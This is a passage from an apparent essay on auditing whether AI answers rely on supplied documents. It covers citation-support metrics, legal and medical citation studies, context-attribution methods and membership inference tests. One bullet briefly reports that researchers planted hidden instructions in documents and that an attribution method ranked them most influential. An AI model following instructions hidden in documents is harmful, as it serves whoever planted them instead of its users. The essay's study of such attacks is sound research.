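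1. *c* on its own does not entail *s*;
2. the other passages in *C* still entail *s* when *c* is removed.

The precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose the hospital assistant receives three passages about the drug in the earlier example. Passage A, from the guideline, gives a standard starting dose of 10 mg a day, or 5 mg for patients with poor kidney function. Passage B is a blood test result showing that this patient's kidney function is poor. Passage C, also from the guideline, tells doctors to repeat the blood test two weeks after starting the drug. The assistant's answer makes four claims.

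| Claim | Cites | Do the passages support it? | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard starting dose is 10 mg a day | A, C | Yes, A alone does | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| This patient should start on 5 mg | A, B | Yes, but only together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Repeat the blood test after two weeks, then every six months | C | Only the first half | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| The tablets can be taken with food | None | No | 0 | None |

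Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are precise, so precision is 60%.

The scores depend on how the checker splits the answer. If it treats the two-week test and the six-monthly test as separate claims, recall rises to three out of five (60%), although the answer hasn't changed. Splitting by sentence can also penalise a reasonable citation. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims in which one source supported both and another supported only the second claim. The ALCE method marked the other source as redundant. An auditor therefore needs to know what counted as a claim to interpret a percentage.

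One ALCE experiment gives an idea of how a support check treats answers recalled from memory. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT gave 40.4% of the expected short answers when it had five passages to read, and citation recall was 73.6%. When it had no passages, it gave 38.3% of the expected answers. A program then attached the best-matching passage it could find to each statement, and citation recall was only 26.7%. So the check rejected most statements written from memory, even though the answers were about as correct. It still isn't a test for memory, because a better search program would have found support for more of the statements, and those that passed were also written from memory, with post-rationalised citations.

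### Legal research tools in 2024

The best-known field test in law is the Stanford-led study by Magesh and colleagues. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before testing, and tested them on three commercial tools and on GPT-4 without any documents. They ran the tests between March and May 2024 and scored every answer by hand. A second scorer agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

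The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim or did not apply. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly cited answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw to just over 40%, and Ask Practical Law AI to fewer than 20%, mostly because it refused to answer or left out citations.

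These figures include answers that were wrong, whatever they cited, so they are not rates of failed support. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including some with false premises, so the figures also don't estimate how often lawyers meet such errors. They noticed the answers changing even during testing, and the products have probably changed a good deal since.

### Medical answers from 2024 to 2026

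The published version of SourceCheckup, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports a broader evaluation of seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

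The 2024 preprint, which tested five older models, helps to explain numbers like these. GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in more than 20% of its responses, so part of the shortfall came from missing citations rather than wrong ones. The type of question also mattered, since sources fully supported close to 80% of responses to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% for questions from a Reddit medical forum. Doctors confirmed the judge's finding for 105 of 110 statements it had marked as unsupported, so the low scores were not simply the result of a harsh judge.

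Jin and colleagues later compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 40 medical questions, asking each model to supply its own citations in various formats. Among citations that matched a real article, they counted how often the title and abstract failed to support the claim. In the standard reference formats, the rate was 45–53% for GPT-5 and 43–56% for GPT-4o, so the newer model was no more reliable per citation. It also made several times as many claims per answer, so readers had more to check.

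The guideline audit in the same paper puts those rates in context. The checker found support for only 54% of the citations in guidelines written by people. By the rule applied to GPT-5, the other 46% would count as hallucinations too. Many of them are probably fine, because the checker saw only the title and abstract, and the supporting detail may be in the full article. A raw failure rate therefore means little without a human baseline. Because the two sets of claims differ, the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-5 cites as well as a guideline committee.

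The newest test, by Zhang and colleagues in September 2026, gave 14 models the same extracts from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions, all written so that the guidelines would contain the answers, and had to attach a quotation from the extracts to each claim. The share of claims fully supported by their quotations ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims.

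Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation left out. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model search for the missing evidence in everything each model had been given. When they included this evidence, the share of claims with full support rose to 85% for Claude Opus 5, and to between 82% and 93% for 11 of the 14 models. Three small models stayed below 45%.

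The same answers can score 37% or 85%, depending on whether the auditor checks them against the quotation or all the supplied text. Zhang and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the models composed their answers from the guidelines and then quoted too little. That is plausible, but a support check can't confirm it, because a well-trained model may know about the 12 weeks without reading the guideline.

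These results can't be read as a trend, because searching the open web is harder than answering from a few selected extracts. They do suggest that strong models now find support for most of what they write when they are given the right text.

### Existence, authority, currency and selection

A claim can follow from its source and still be unsafe to act on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The third covers how authoritative and current the source is. An auditor also needs to know whether other sources contradict the claim.

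The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists, because a program can look it up. Systems that search a collection before answering seem to have largely stopped inventing sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a clinical assistant of this kind, and confirmed no fabrications. By contrast, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, found that only 49% of citations had fully correct details, although small typing errors counted as failures. Neither study tested whether the sources supported the claims.

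Authority matters most in law, where a real case can come from the wrong court or concern the wrong statute. When Magesh and colleagues asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about deadlines in tax court. Citing law that did not apply contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinated answers, depending on the commercial tool.

A claim can be out of date even when it matches the wording of the cited source. Lexis+ AI gave the researchers an answer that listed sleeping on state land without permission as a crime in Missouri and cited *Byrd v. State*. The Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down in *Byrd*, but the opinion also describes the law, so an entailment checker could well pass the claim. A currency check needs information from outside the passage, such as a list of overruled cases or of current guideline editions.

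The check also has to cover the claim as well as the citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw wrote its statements first, added citations in a second pass, and left out any case that its own database marked as bad law. In one answer, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled Missouri case without a citation. If their guess is right, the filter left the error in place and removed the citation that would have given the reader the best chance of spotting it.

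Selection is the hardest of the four to check, because the evidence is in documents that the answer doesn't cite. An assistant could write that a borrower has a steady salary, cite her payslips correctly, and omit three missed payments recorded elsewhere in the file. Recall and precision would both be 100%. In US courts, lawyers must disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. A lawyer who relies on a tool that cites only helpful cases could easily breach that duty.

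To catch omissions, a checker has to work in the other direction, from the documents to the answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this for scientific papers. It splits both the papers and the answer into claims, then shows the reader which of the papers' claims the answer left out. BioACE, an automatic scoring system for biomedical answers by Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), also assesses completeness.

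### Does origin matter once every claim is verified?

The main objection to relying on checked citations is that agreement between a claim and a source does not show where the claim came from. If a model gives a dose of 10 mg, the claim gets the same score whether the model recalled the dose or read it in the document supplied. Entailment checkers do no better than chance at telling such claims apart.

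Defenders can accept all this and reply that the origin of a claim stops mattering once every claim has been verified. A program can open the cited page for every answer, which addresses the earlier worry that nobody will do so for the thousandth. If the model recalls a dose that is out of date after a revision, the automatic check will reject it and the hospital can withhold the answer. The hospital then loses some answers but avoids a wrong prescription.

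This is a good reply, and I expect the check to be enough in practice for many uses if it runs on every answer and the hospital acts on the result. But showing a busy reader the result doesn't ensure that the reader acts on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit AI-written text, once with the PaperTrail interface and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, which showed them the evidence for each claim, but they kept just as much of its text.

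The check must also cover the right claim. "The standard starting dose is 10 mg" follows from the guideline, so it would pass even if the patient had poor kidney function and needed 5 mg. An assistant that recalls standard doses will often produce true sentences like this that don't help the patient. To reject the answer, the checker has to use the patient's record to determine whether the sources support this dose for this patient.

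In law, a checked citation is enough where the rule concerns the truth of what someone submits, as Rule 11 does, provided that the lawyer reads every cited case, confirms that it is still good law and looks for contrary authority. A vendor's automatic check can help but can't replace the lawyer's own reading. A checked citation is also enough under the more likely reading of the FDA's fourth criterion.

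A checked citation is not enough where the law concerns what led to a decision, as do California's rule for insurers' tools and Regulation B's rule on stating reasons. An inspector could verify every sentence of a refusal letter against the applicant's file and still not know whether any of those facts led to the refusal. Checking citations is an easy way to find decisions worth investigating, but a letter that passes does not show whether the lender complied.

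## The view that a document's influence can be measured

Supporters of context attribution treat reliance as a causal relation and try to measure it directly. An auditor removes part of the supplied text and computes how much less likely the original answer becomes. If "10 mg" becomes much less likely without the guideline, the guideline influenced the answer, whether or not the answer cites it. A support check can't show this influence because it only compares the claim with the document.

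Measuring a document's influence does not depend on the model's own citations, which may come from a process separate from the one that produced the answer. An auditor who can rerun the model can also check a passage's influence score by removing the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that if the passage led to the answer, removing it should change the answer.

### Removing one passage at a time

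The simplest method is leave-one-out. A program removes one passage, keeps the others and computes the probability that the model would still have written the original answer. It uses the probability of each word in that answer, so the model doesn't need to write a new one. To score a single claim, the program also keeps everything the model wrote before that claim.

Using the earlier notation, the score of passage *i* is

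log *p*(*a* | *D*, *q*) − log *p*(*a* | *D* without *i*, *q*).

The logarithm is convenient because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums.

Suppose the hospital assistant receives two passages that both give a starting dose of 10 mg, one from the guideline and one from the hospital's own drug list. The table gives the probability of the answer "10 mg" for two versions of the model, one that learned the dose in training and one that did not.

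| Passages supplied | Model that remembers the dose | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either one alone | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.05 |

For the model that has memorized the dose, each passage scores log 0.95 − log 0.94, or about 0.011. Removing either passage lowers the answer's probability by one percentage point. Removing both lowers it by five points, more than the two separate losses combined. Each passage looks unimportant because the program removes it while the other is still there, and because the model can produce the dose from memory even without both.

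The other model depends almost entirely on the passages, yet its leave-one-out scores are identical. A low leave-one-out score can therefore mean either that the model had the information in its memory or that another passage repeated it.

### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes several parts of the context at once. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
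2. Draw a random removal pattern that keeps each source with probability one half. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. For each pattern, compute the probability *p* of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a straight line fits them badly, while log-odds have no such limits.
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present.
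5. Use the weight of each source in the equation as its score.

The equation is

log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one demonstration, 32 patterns were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

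In another example, Llama-3-70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released the solo album *Grace for Drowning* in 2011. The context sentence about the album's release had the highest weight, 7.96. According to the fitted equation, including that sentence multiplied the odds of the answer by almost 3,000.

Random removal partly solves the problem in the dose example, because a quarter of the patterns remove both passages. If the fit uses all four combinations equally and has no LASSO penalty, each passage gets a weight of 0.37 for the model that remembers the dose and 2.94 for the one that doesn't, so the scores now distinguish the two models.

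The advantage shrinks as more documents repeat the same information. If ten documents in a hospital's collection give the dose, only about one pattern in a thousand removes them all, so 32 runs will usually not include one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear equation fails when many sources contain the same information. They suggest testing its predictions on a few held-back patterns, but each of those is just as unlikely to remove all ten copies.

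### Dividing the credit between passages

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, a passage's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the probability of the answer when the passages are added to the prompt one at a time, taken over every possible order.

For the model that memorized the dose, the first passage added raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.94, and the second raises it to 0.95. Each passage comes first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025. For the other model, each passage's average contribution is (0.89 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.45.

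| Score of each passage | Model that remembers the dose | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, in log-probability | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| ContextCite-style fit, in log-odds | 0.37 | 2.94 |
| Shapley value, in probability | 0.025 | 0.45 |

Shapley values work well when passages repeat each other, but they can understate a passage's influence when it repeats something the model learned in training. In the first column, the model reaches 0.90 without the two passages, so they share only 0.05, even if the model took the dose from them.

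Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for a small number of documents. The paper also says that treating documents as independent is unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

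Some researchers reduce the computation by calculating Shapley values for something simpler than the language model. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores an internal representation of the text before each word of the context. For each word of the answer, it finds the stored representations most similar to that of the text before the word, and uses the context words that followed them to predict it. A context word gets credit if it helps this prediction. Exact values are then quick to compute, but they describe the simpler prediction method, which is only a stand-in for how the model chose the word.

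*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a judge model to score how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then calculates each source's share of the credit exactly. It was designed for paying publishers and may be a fair way to do that. For an auditor, it shows whether a source supports the answer, but not whether the answer relied on it, because a page that the answering model ignored would still get credit if it agreed with the answer.

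### Reading the model's internal signals

Other methods use signals from inside the model. An obvious one is attention, the weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention to rank sources, the rankings were nearly as good as ContextCite's on Llama-3-8B but poor on Phi-3-mini, another small model, so an auditor could not assume that the method would work on an untested model.

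*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a two-step method. First, it compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the documents, and selects the words whose predictions shift most. Second, for each selected word, it finds the word the model would have predicted without the documents. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, to find the words in the documents that favoured the actual word over the alternative.

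On 1,144 test examples in five languages, a calibrated version of MIRAGE agreed with human labels about 87% of the time, compared with 84% for an entailment checker with machine translation. This agreement is weak evidence that MIRAGE detects reliance, because the labels recorded whether a document supported the answer rather than whether the model had used it. MIRAGE's first step has the same weakness as removal. If the model would have written "10" without the documents, the prediction hardly shifts and MIRAGE may not trace the word at all.

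Probes avoid removal. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam, trained probes to tell recalled answers from answers read in the context. They first tested which names from Wikipedia passages each model could recall. They then deleted those names from the passages, so the model had to recall them, and left in the names it could not recall, so it had to read them.

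The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.66, so the wording explains only part of the probes' performance. The probes were also 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. When the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, a probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present.

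For an auditor, the most interesting cases are those where the model can answer without the passage but the passage also contains the answer. Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. The altered-passage tests by Abbas and colleagues used different questions, but both results suggest that models often rely on a passage they don't need. However, Brink and colleagues had no independent way to check the 87.1%, because nobody knows the true source of an answer when both the model's memory and the passage could have supplied it. They had trained the probe on cases with only one possible source.

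The probe is also easy to mislead. When an unrelated passage contained the answer word for word, the probe's score fell to 0.72, even though the model still had to recall the answer from memory. Each model needs its own probe, which may need retraining if the model is retrained. The method works poorly on answers that do not centre on a name, including many clinical and legal answers.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that statements that conflict with a model's memory produce different patterns in its hidden states from statements that agree with it. A probe for this difference could help an auditor choose which answers to examine, but it can't show whether the model followed the document or its memory.

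### Influence that passes through earlier sentences

A document can influence a claim indirectly, through something the model wrote earlier in the same answer. Suppose a bank's assistant writes that a borrower's monthly income is $6,000, then that her debt payments of $2,400 take up 40% of it. Removing her payslip makes the first statement less likely. But when the program scores the second statement, it keeps the first in the answer. The income is still available to the model, so the payslip appears not to matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in ContextCite.

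The problem grows when a model reasons at length before it answers. Walker and Ewetz (2025) address it in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* with a method called CAGE, which scores how strongly each word of the answer depends on every earlier word, including the model's own, and follows those links back to the prompt. CAGE improved several existing methods, with average gains of up to 40% on the paper's measures of accuracy.

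CAGE has a drawback for auditing reliance because it attributes no influence to the model's memory. It scales the influences on each word of the answer to add up to one and traces them all back to the prompt. If the model recalled a dose from memory, CAGE would still divide all the influence on that dose among the words of the question and the documents.

### Access and cost

Most of these methods need more access to a commercial model than a hospital or bank has, since many of the strongest models return only text. Leave-one-out and ContextCite need the probability of a fixed answer under altered prompts, while MIRAGE and the probes need the model's internals.

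An auditor who can see only a model's text output can rerun the question without a document and compare the two answers. This misses any effect too small to change the wording. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train a separate model on a closed model's past prompts and responses. A small program then uses what that model has learned to pick out the sentences in a prompt that probably influenced the response. They describe the result as observational rather than causal. It reflects which prompts and responses tend to go together and does not show what produced a particular answer.

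| Method | Access needed | Extra runs for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of the original answer | One per passage |
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer | 32 in most tests |
| Exact Shapley values | Probability of the original answer | One per combination of passages |
| MIRAGE | Full model weights | One without documents, plus gradient calculations |
| Probes | Hidden states | None, once someone has trained the probe |
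| Comparing rerun answers | Text only | One per passage |
| Trained stand-in model | Text only | None, after training on many past responses |

For ten retrieved passages, leave-one-out takes little enough computation to run on every disputed answer. Scoring every word of a long file takes far more, because a prompt of 50,000 tokens needs 50,000 runs.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues show how to estimate all of these scores with far fewer runs than deleting tokens one by one requires. They calculate how the output changes when they weaken many tokens slightly at once, in random proportions, and work out each token's effect from the results. To keep the error within about ε, they need a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, which does not depend on the prompt's length. They also prove that no method with the same kind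 of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens have little effect on the output. The paper's measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, and each run takes more compute than an ordinary one. Small effects still take many runs to detect. For an error of 0.01, about the size of the effects in the dose example, the formula gives more than 200 runs before multiplying by the constant factor. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it would also give low scores to passages that repeat each other or the model's memory.

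### What happens after a model learns the text

The dose example assumes that learning a fact in training lowers the scores of passages that contain it. In July, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. To control what the models knew, they fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The models clearly learned the material, since without any documents, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

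The researchers then built a test of 1,987 questions, each with six passages. Three passages came from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection the models had not seen during fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined the six into one smooth document, and the researchers tracked where each part came from.

They tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM. AttriBoT is a faster approximation of leave-one-out. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and continues with the highest-scoring parts. Each method ranked the same passages for the original model and for the fine-tuned one. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and agreement at the top of the rankings counts most.

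| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the weakest of these scores are barely better than chance. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the answer fell after fine-tuning, as expected from the dose example. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly overall, although its rankings shifted.

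Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its rank whether or not the model has learned its contents. A defender of attribution can reply that if the model now recalls a fact it used to take from the passage, the passage has less influence, and a good method should reflect that. Fine-tuning also changes more than a model's knowledge, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the learned facts from the effect of further training in general. The shifting rankings therefore don't prove that the scores are wrong, but they do show that a score depends on the model as well as the passage, so an auditor can't carry it over to the next version of the model.

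The researchers also tested whether the scores could be used to separate new passages from those the model had already learned. They labelled a passage as new if its score was relatively high and as already learned if it was low. The best result, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, was 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. Changing the cut-off did not help.

This result is damaging, but the test was very hard for methods based on removal because it used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly without any documents. Removing a passage may then have little effect on the answer, even if the passage is new to the model. The labels also recorded where each passage came from, not whether the model used it, and a model can use a supplied passage even if it has memorised it. The test therefore shows that an auditor can't use these scores to determine whether a passage gave the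 model anything new when the model could already answer the question. This situation matters most for standard doses and leading cases. The test doesn't show that attribution fails to detect reliance in general.

### Why the usual quality measures miss the problem

Researchers usually judge attribution methods in two ways. One is to remove the passages a method scores highest and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. The other is to remove random groups of passages and check whether the method's scores predict which removals lower that probability the most.

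A method can therefore score very well on these measures and still give an auditor little evidence about reliance. In the dose example, the leave-one-out score of 0.011 perfectly predicts what happens when someone removes one passage. On the first measure, no method can beat leave-one-out at choosing a single passage. ContextCite scored up to 0.97 out of 1 on the second measure when Trinh and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B. However, its rankings for the same model before and after fine-tuning agreed at only 0.42. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but they are compatible because a method can accurately predict the effects of removals for one model even if its scores change for another.

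Trinh and colleagues propose checking whether the model still gets the right answer with only the top-ranked passages, to see whether they are sufficient, and then with only those passages removed, to see whether they are necessary. With the original Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered the whole gain in accuracy from the documents. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other passages could partly replace them. An auditor who ran only the removal test would have underestimated what the top three could do.

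### Measuring citations and influence separately

A system can record both what a model cites and what influences its answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, June 2026) describes one that measures three things separately: whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the sources a benchmark lists as relevant, and whether removing each document changes the output. Faizan and Alharthi ran it with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.5% correctly, while its citations scored 71.6%. It often cited the right documents but still gave an answer the benchmark marked wrong.

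Those results don't measure influence, because Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal tests for the full run. With ten documents per question, the tests would have needed about 11 runs per question instead of one. Their only evidence on influence is a worked example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. When the researchers removed each document in turn, seven that the model had not cited counted as influential, and one of the two it had cited did not.

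The example illustrates how the documents a model cites could differ from those that influence its answer, but the measurement is too crude to show that they did. The researchers had no access to the model's probabilities, so they compared the wording and citations of its answers before and after removing each document. The average change was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten documents, an average that high means that each scored at least 0.65, including the cited document that the system labelled a "hallucinated citation". The model rewrote nearly everything when almost any document was removed. This may be because a small model's wording is unstable, and it is little help in identifying which documents the model used for the two men's nationality.

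Faizan and Alharthi's mathematical result is more useful. It applies when the model always writes its most likely next word and is confident about each one. If removing a document then changes the answer, the document must have shifted the model's probabilities by at least a certain amount. But a document can also shift the probabilities without changing the answer. If removing it lowers the probability of "10" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still writes "10", and comparing the two answers shows no influence. Faizan and Alharthi therefore warn against reading their "low influence" label as proof that a document had no effect.

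### High scores and low scores

Defenders of attribution make the same distinction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wrote in their original paper that a source can support a statement and still score low, because the model had already learned the fact and did not rely on the source. On this view, the score is correct, and it is a mistake to read it as a measure of the source's relevance. Leave-one-out addresses the Supreme Court's question in *Safeco*, whether the result would have been different without the evidence. If the answer still has a probability of 0.94 without the guideline, the guideline was not necessary.

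This is a good defence of the method, but it goes too far if it treats every low score as a sign that the model did not rely on the source. A model may use a page even when it could have given the same answer without it. Abbas and colleagues, who compared ten methods for detecting reliance, object to deletion for this reason. A hospital also can't use a low score to predict what the model will do when the page is revised to give a new dose, because deleting the page only shows what the model answers from memory.

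A high score is much better evidence. It shows that, for this model, question and set of documents, taking the passage away made the original words less likely. Even so, it leaves several things open:

- **Support.** The model may have misread the passage or followed an instruction hidden in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.
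- **Wording.** The passage may have affected the phrasing and not the fact. Without the guideline, a model might write "10 mg daily" instead of "10 mg once a day". An auditor can reduce this problem by scoring only the number.
- **Side effects of removal.** Deleting a sentence can change what the rest of the text means. If a patient's notes mention her mother and then say "she is allergic to penicillin", removing the sentence about the mother turns the allergy into the patient's.

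An auditor can deal with the first of these problems by combining the two kinds of check, finding the passages that influenced a claim and then testing whether they support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B, which judged its own answers better when given only the most influential sentences than when given the whole context.

When a document scores low, the most useful next step is to run the question again without any documents. If the probability of the answer falls sharply, as it does from 0.95 to 0.05 in the dose example, the documents together influenced the answer even though each one scored low. If the probability is still 0.90, the model could have answered from memory, but the low scores don't show whether it did.

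This limits how an inspector could use attribution under California's rule for insurers' tools. If a patient needs an unusually long stay, a high score for the physiotherapist's note is good evidence that the tool used her record. For a typical patient, the tool might recommend the usual 14 days with or without the note. A low score would then be no evidence of whether the insurer complied with the rule.

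## The view that memory must be ruled out: membership inference and training dates

An auditor can also show reliance by elimination. If a model could not have learned an answer in training but answers correctly once it has the documents, the answer must have come from the documents. This would settle cases that context attribution can't, where a document gets a low score and the auditor can't tell whether the model answered from memory.

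As stated, the argument leaves out guessing. Many drugs have a starting dose of 5, 10 or 20 mg, so a model will guess some starting doses correctly even for drugs it has never encountered. An auditor therefore has to rule out good guesses as well as memory. To rule out memory, the auditor can test whether the model trained on the document, or use documents written after training ended. Tests for training data are poor evidence for this purpose. Dates are much better evidence, but they only help with some documents.

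### How a membership test works

Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced it as a threat to privacy. One of their test cases was a set of hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data reveals something about a patient. For a language model, the test has four steps:

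1. **Score the text.** The simplest score is the loss, the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Training on a text lowers its loss.
2. **Compare the score.** Some texts have a low loss only because they are formulaic. The tester needs to know what the loss would have been without training on the text. The best comparison is with reference models trained in the same way but without it. A cheaper one is with similar texts that the model has not seen.
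3. **Set a threshold.** The tester might choose one that only 1% of unseen texts would pass, which is a false-positive rate of 1%.
4. **Count the catches.** The true-positive rate is the share of real training texts that pass the same threshold.

Researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

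### What a result is worth

The best measurement of these rates comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated one stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose makers publish the training data and its exact order. They randomly chose one document from each matched pair to insert into the data. The makers' original model, trained the same way without the insertions, served as the reference. No real auditor would have such a close comparison. Even with it, the AUROC was 0.767 for documents that appeared once in the training data, and the test caught only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

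Suppose a hospital's collection holds 10,000 documents, and the model trained on 500 of them. With the same error rates, the test would give these results:

| | In the training data | Not in the training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 95 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 481 | 9,405 | 9,886 |

Only 19 of the 114 flagged documents, or 17%, were in the training data. In general, if a share π of the documents were in the training data, Bayes' theorem gives

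P(in training | flagged) = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*),

where *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. If half the documents were in the training data, a flag would be right 79% of the time. If only 0.2% were, it would be right less than 1% of the time.

The argument by elimination depends on showing that the model did not train on the document. Before the test, each document had a 5% chance of being in the training data. For a document that the test did not flag, the chance is still 4.9% (481 out of 9,886), so the auditor learns almost nothing from a clean result.

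### How well the tests work on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested existing membership inference methods on language models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat chance in most settings. One reason is that a model trains on a vast amount of text and goes through it only a few times, so one text leaves little trace. Another is that there is no sharp boundary between training texts and other texts.

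The methods may have been weak, since most researchers had avoided the expense of training reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models. Their attacks, which used 128 reference models per test, clearly beat chance, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It reached 0.744 for a small model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it.

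In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got similar results with 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They matched training texts and unseen texts as closely as they could for quality, date and vocabulary, and the best methods averaged 0.68. Purpose-built sets of maths problems were much easier to detect, with some scores close to 1.0 for the largest model. Without this matching, scores changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling.

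Documents are easier to detect when the model has trained on them repeatedly. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test detected 6% of research papers that the model had trained on once and 79% of those it had trained on eight times. The test might therefore work on leading statutes and national guidelines, which many websites copy, but an auditor would already suspect that a model had trained on those. Whole collections are also easier to detect than single documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to test reliably whether the model had trained on a set of documents. This could help a publisher with a large archive, but not a hospital asking about one guideline.

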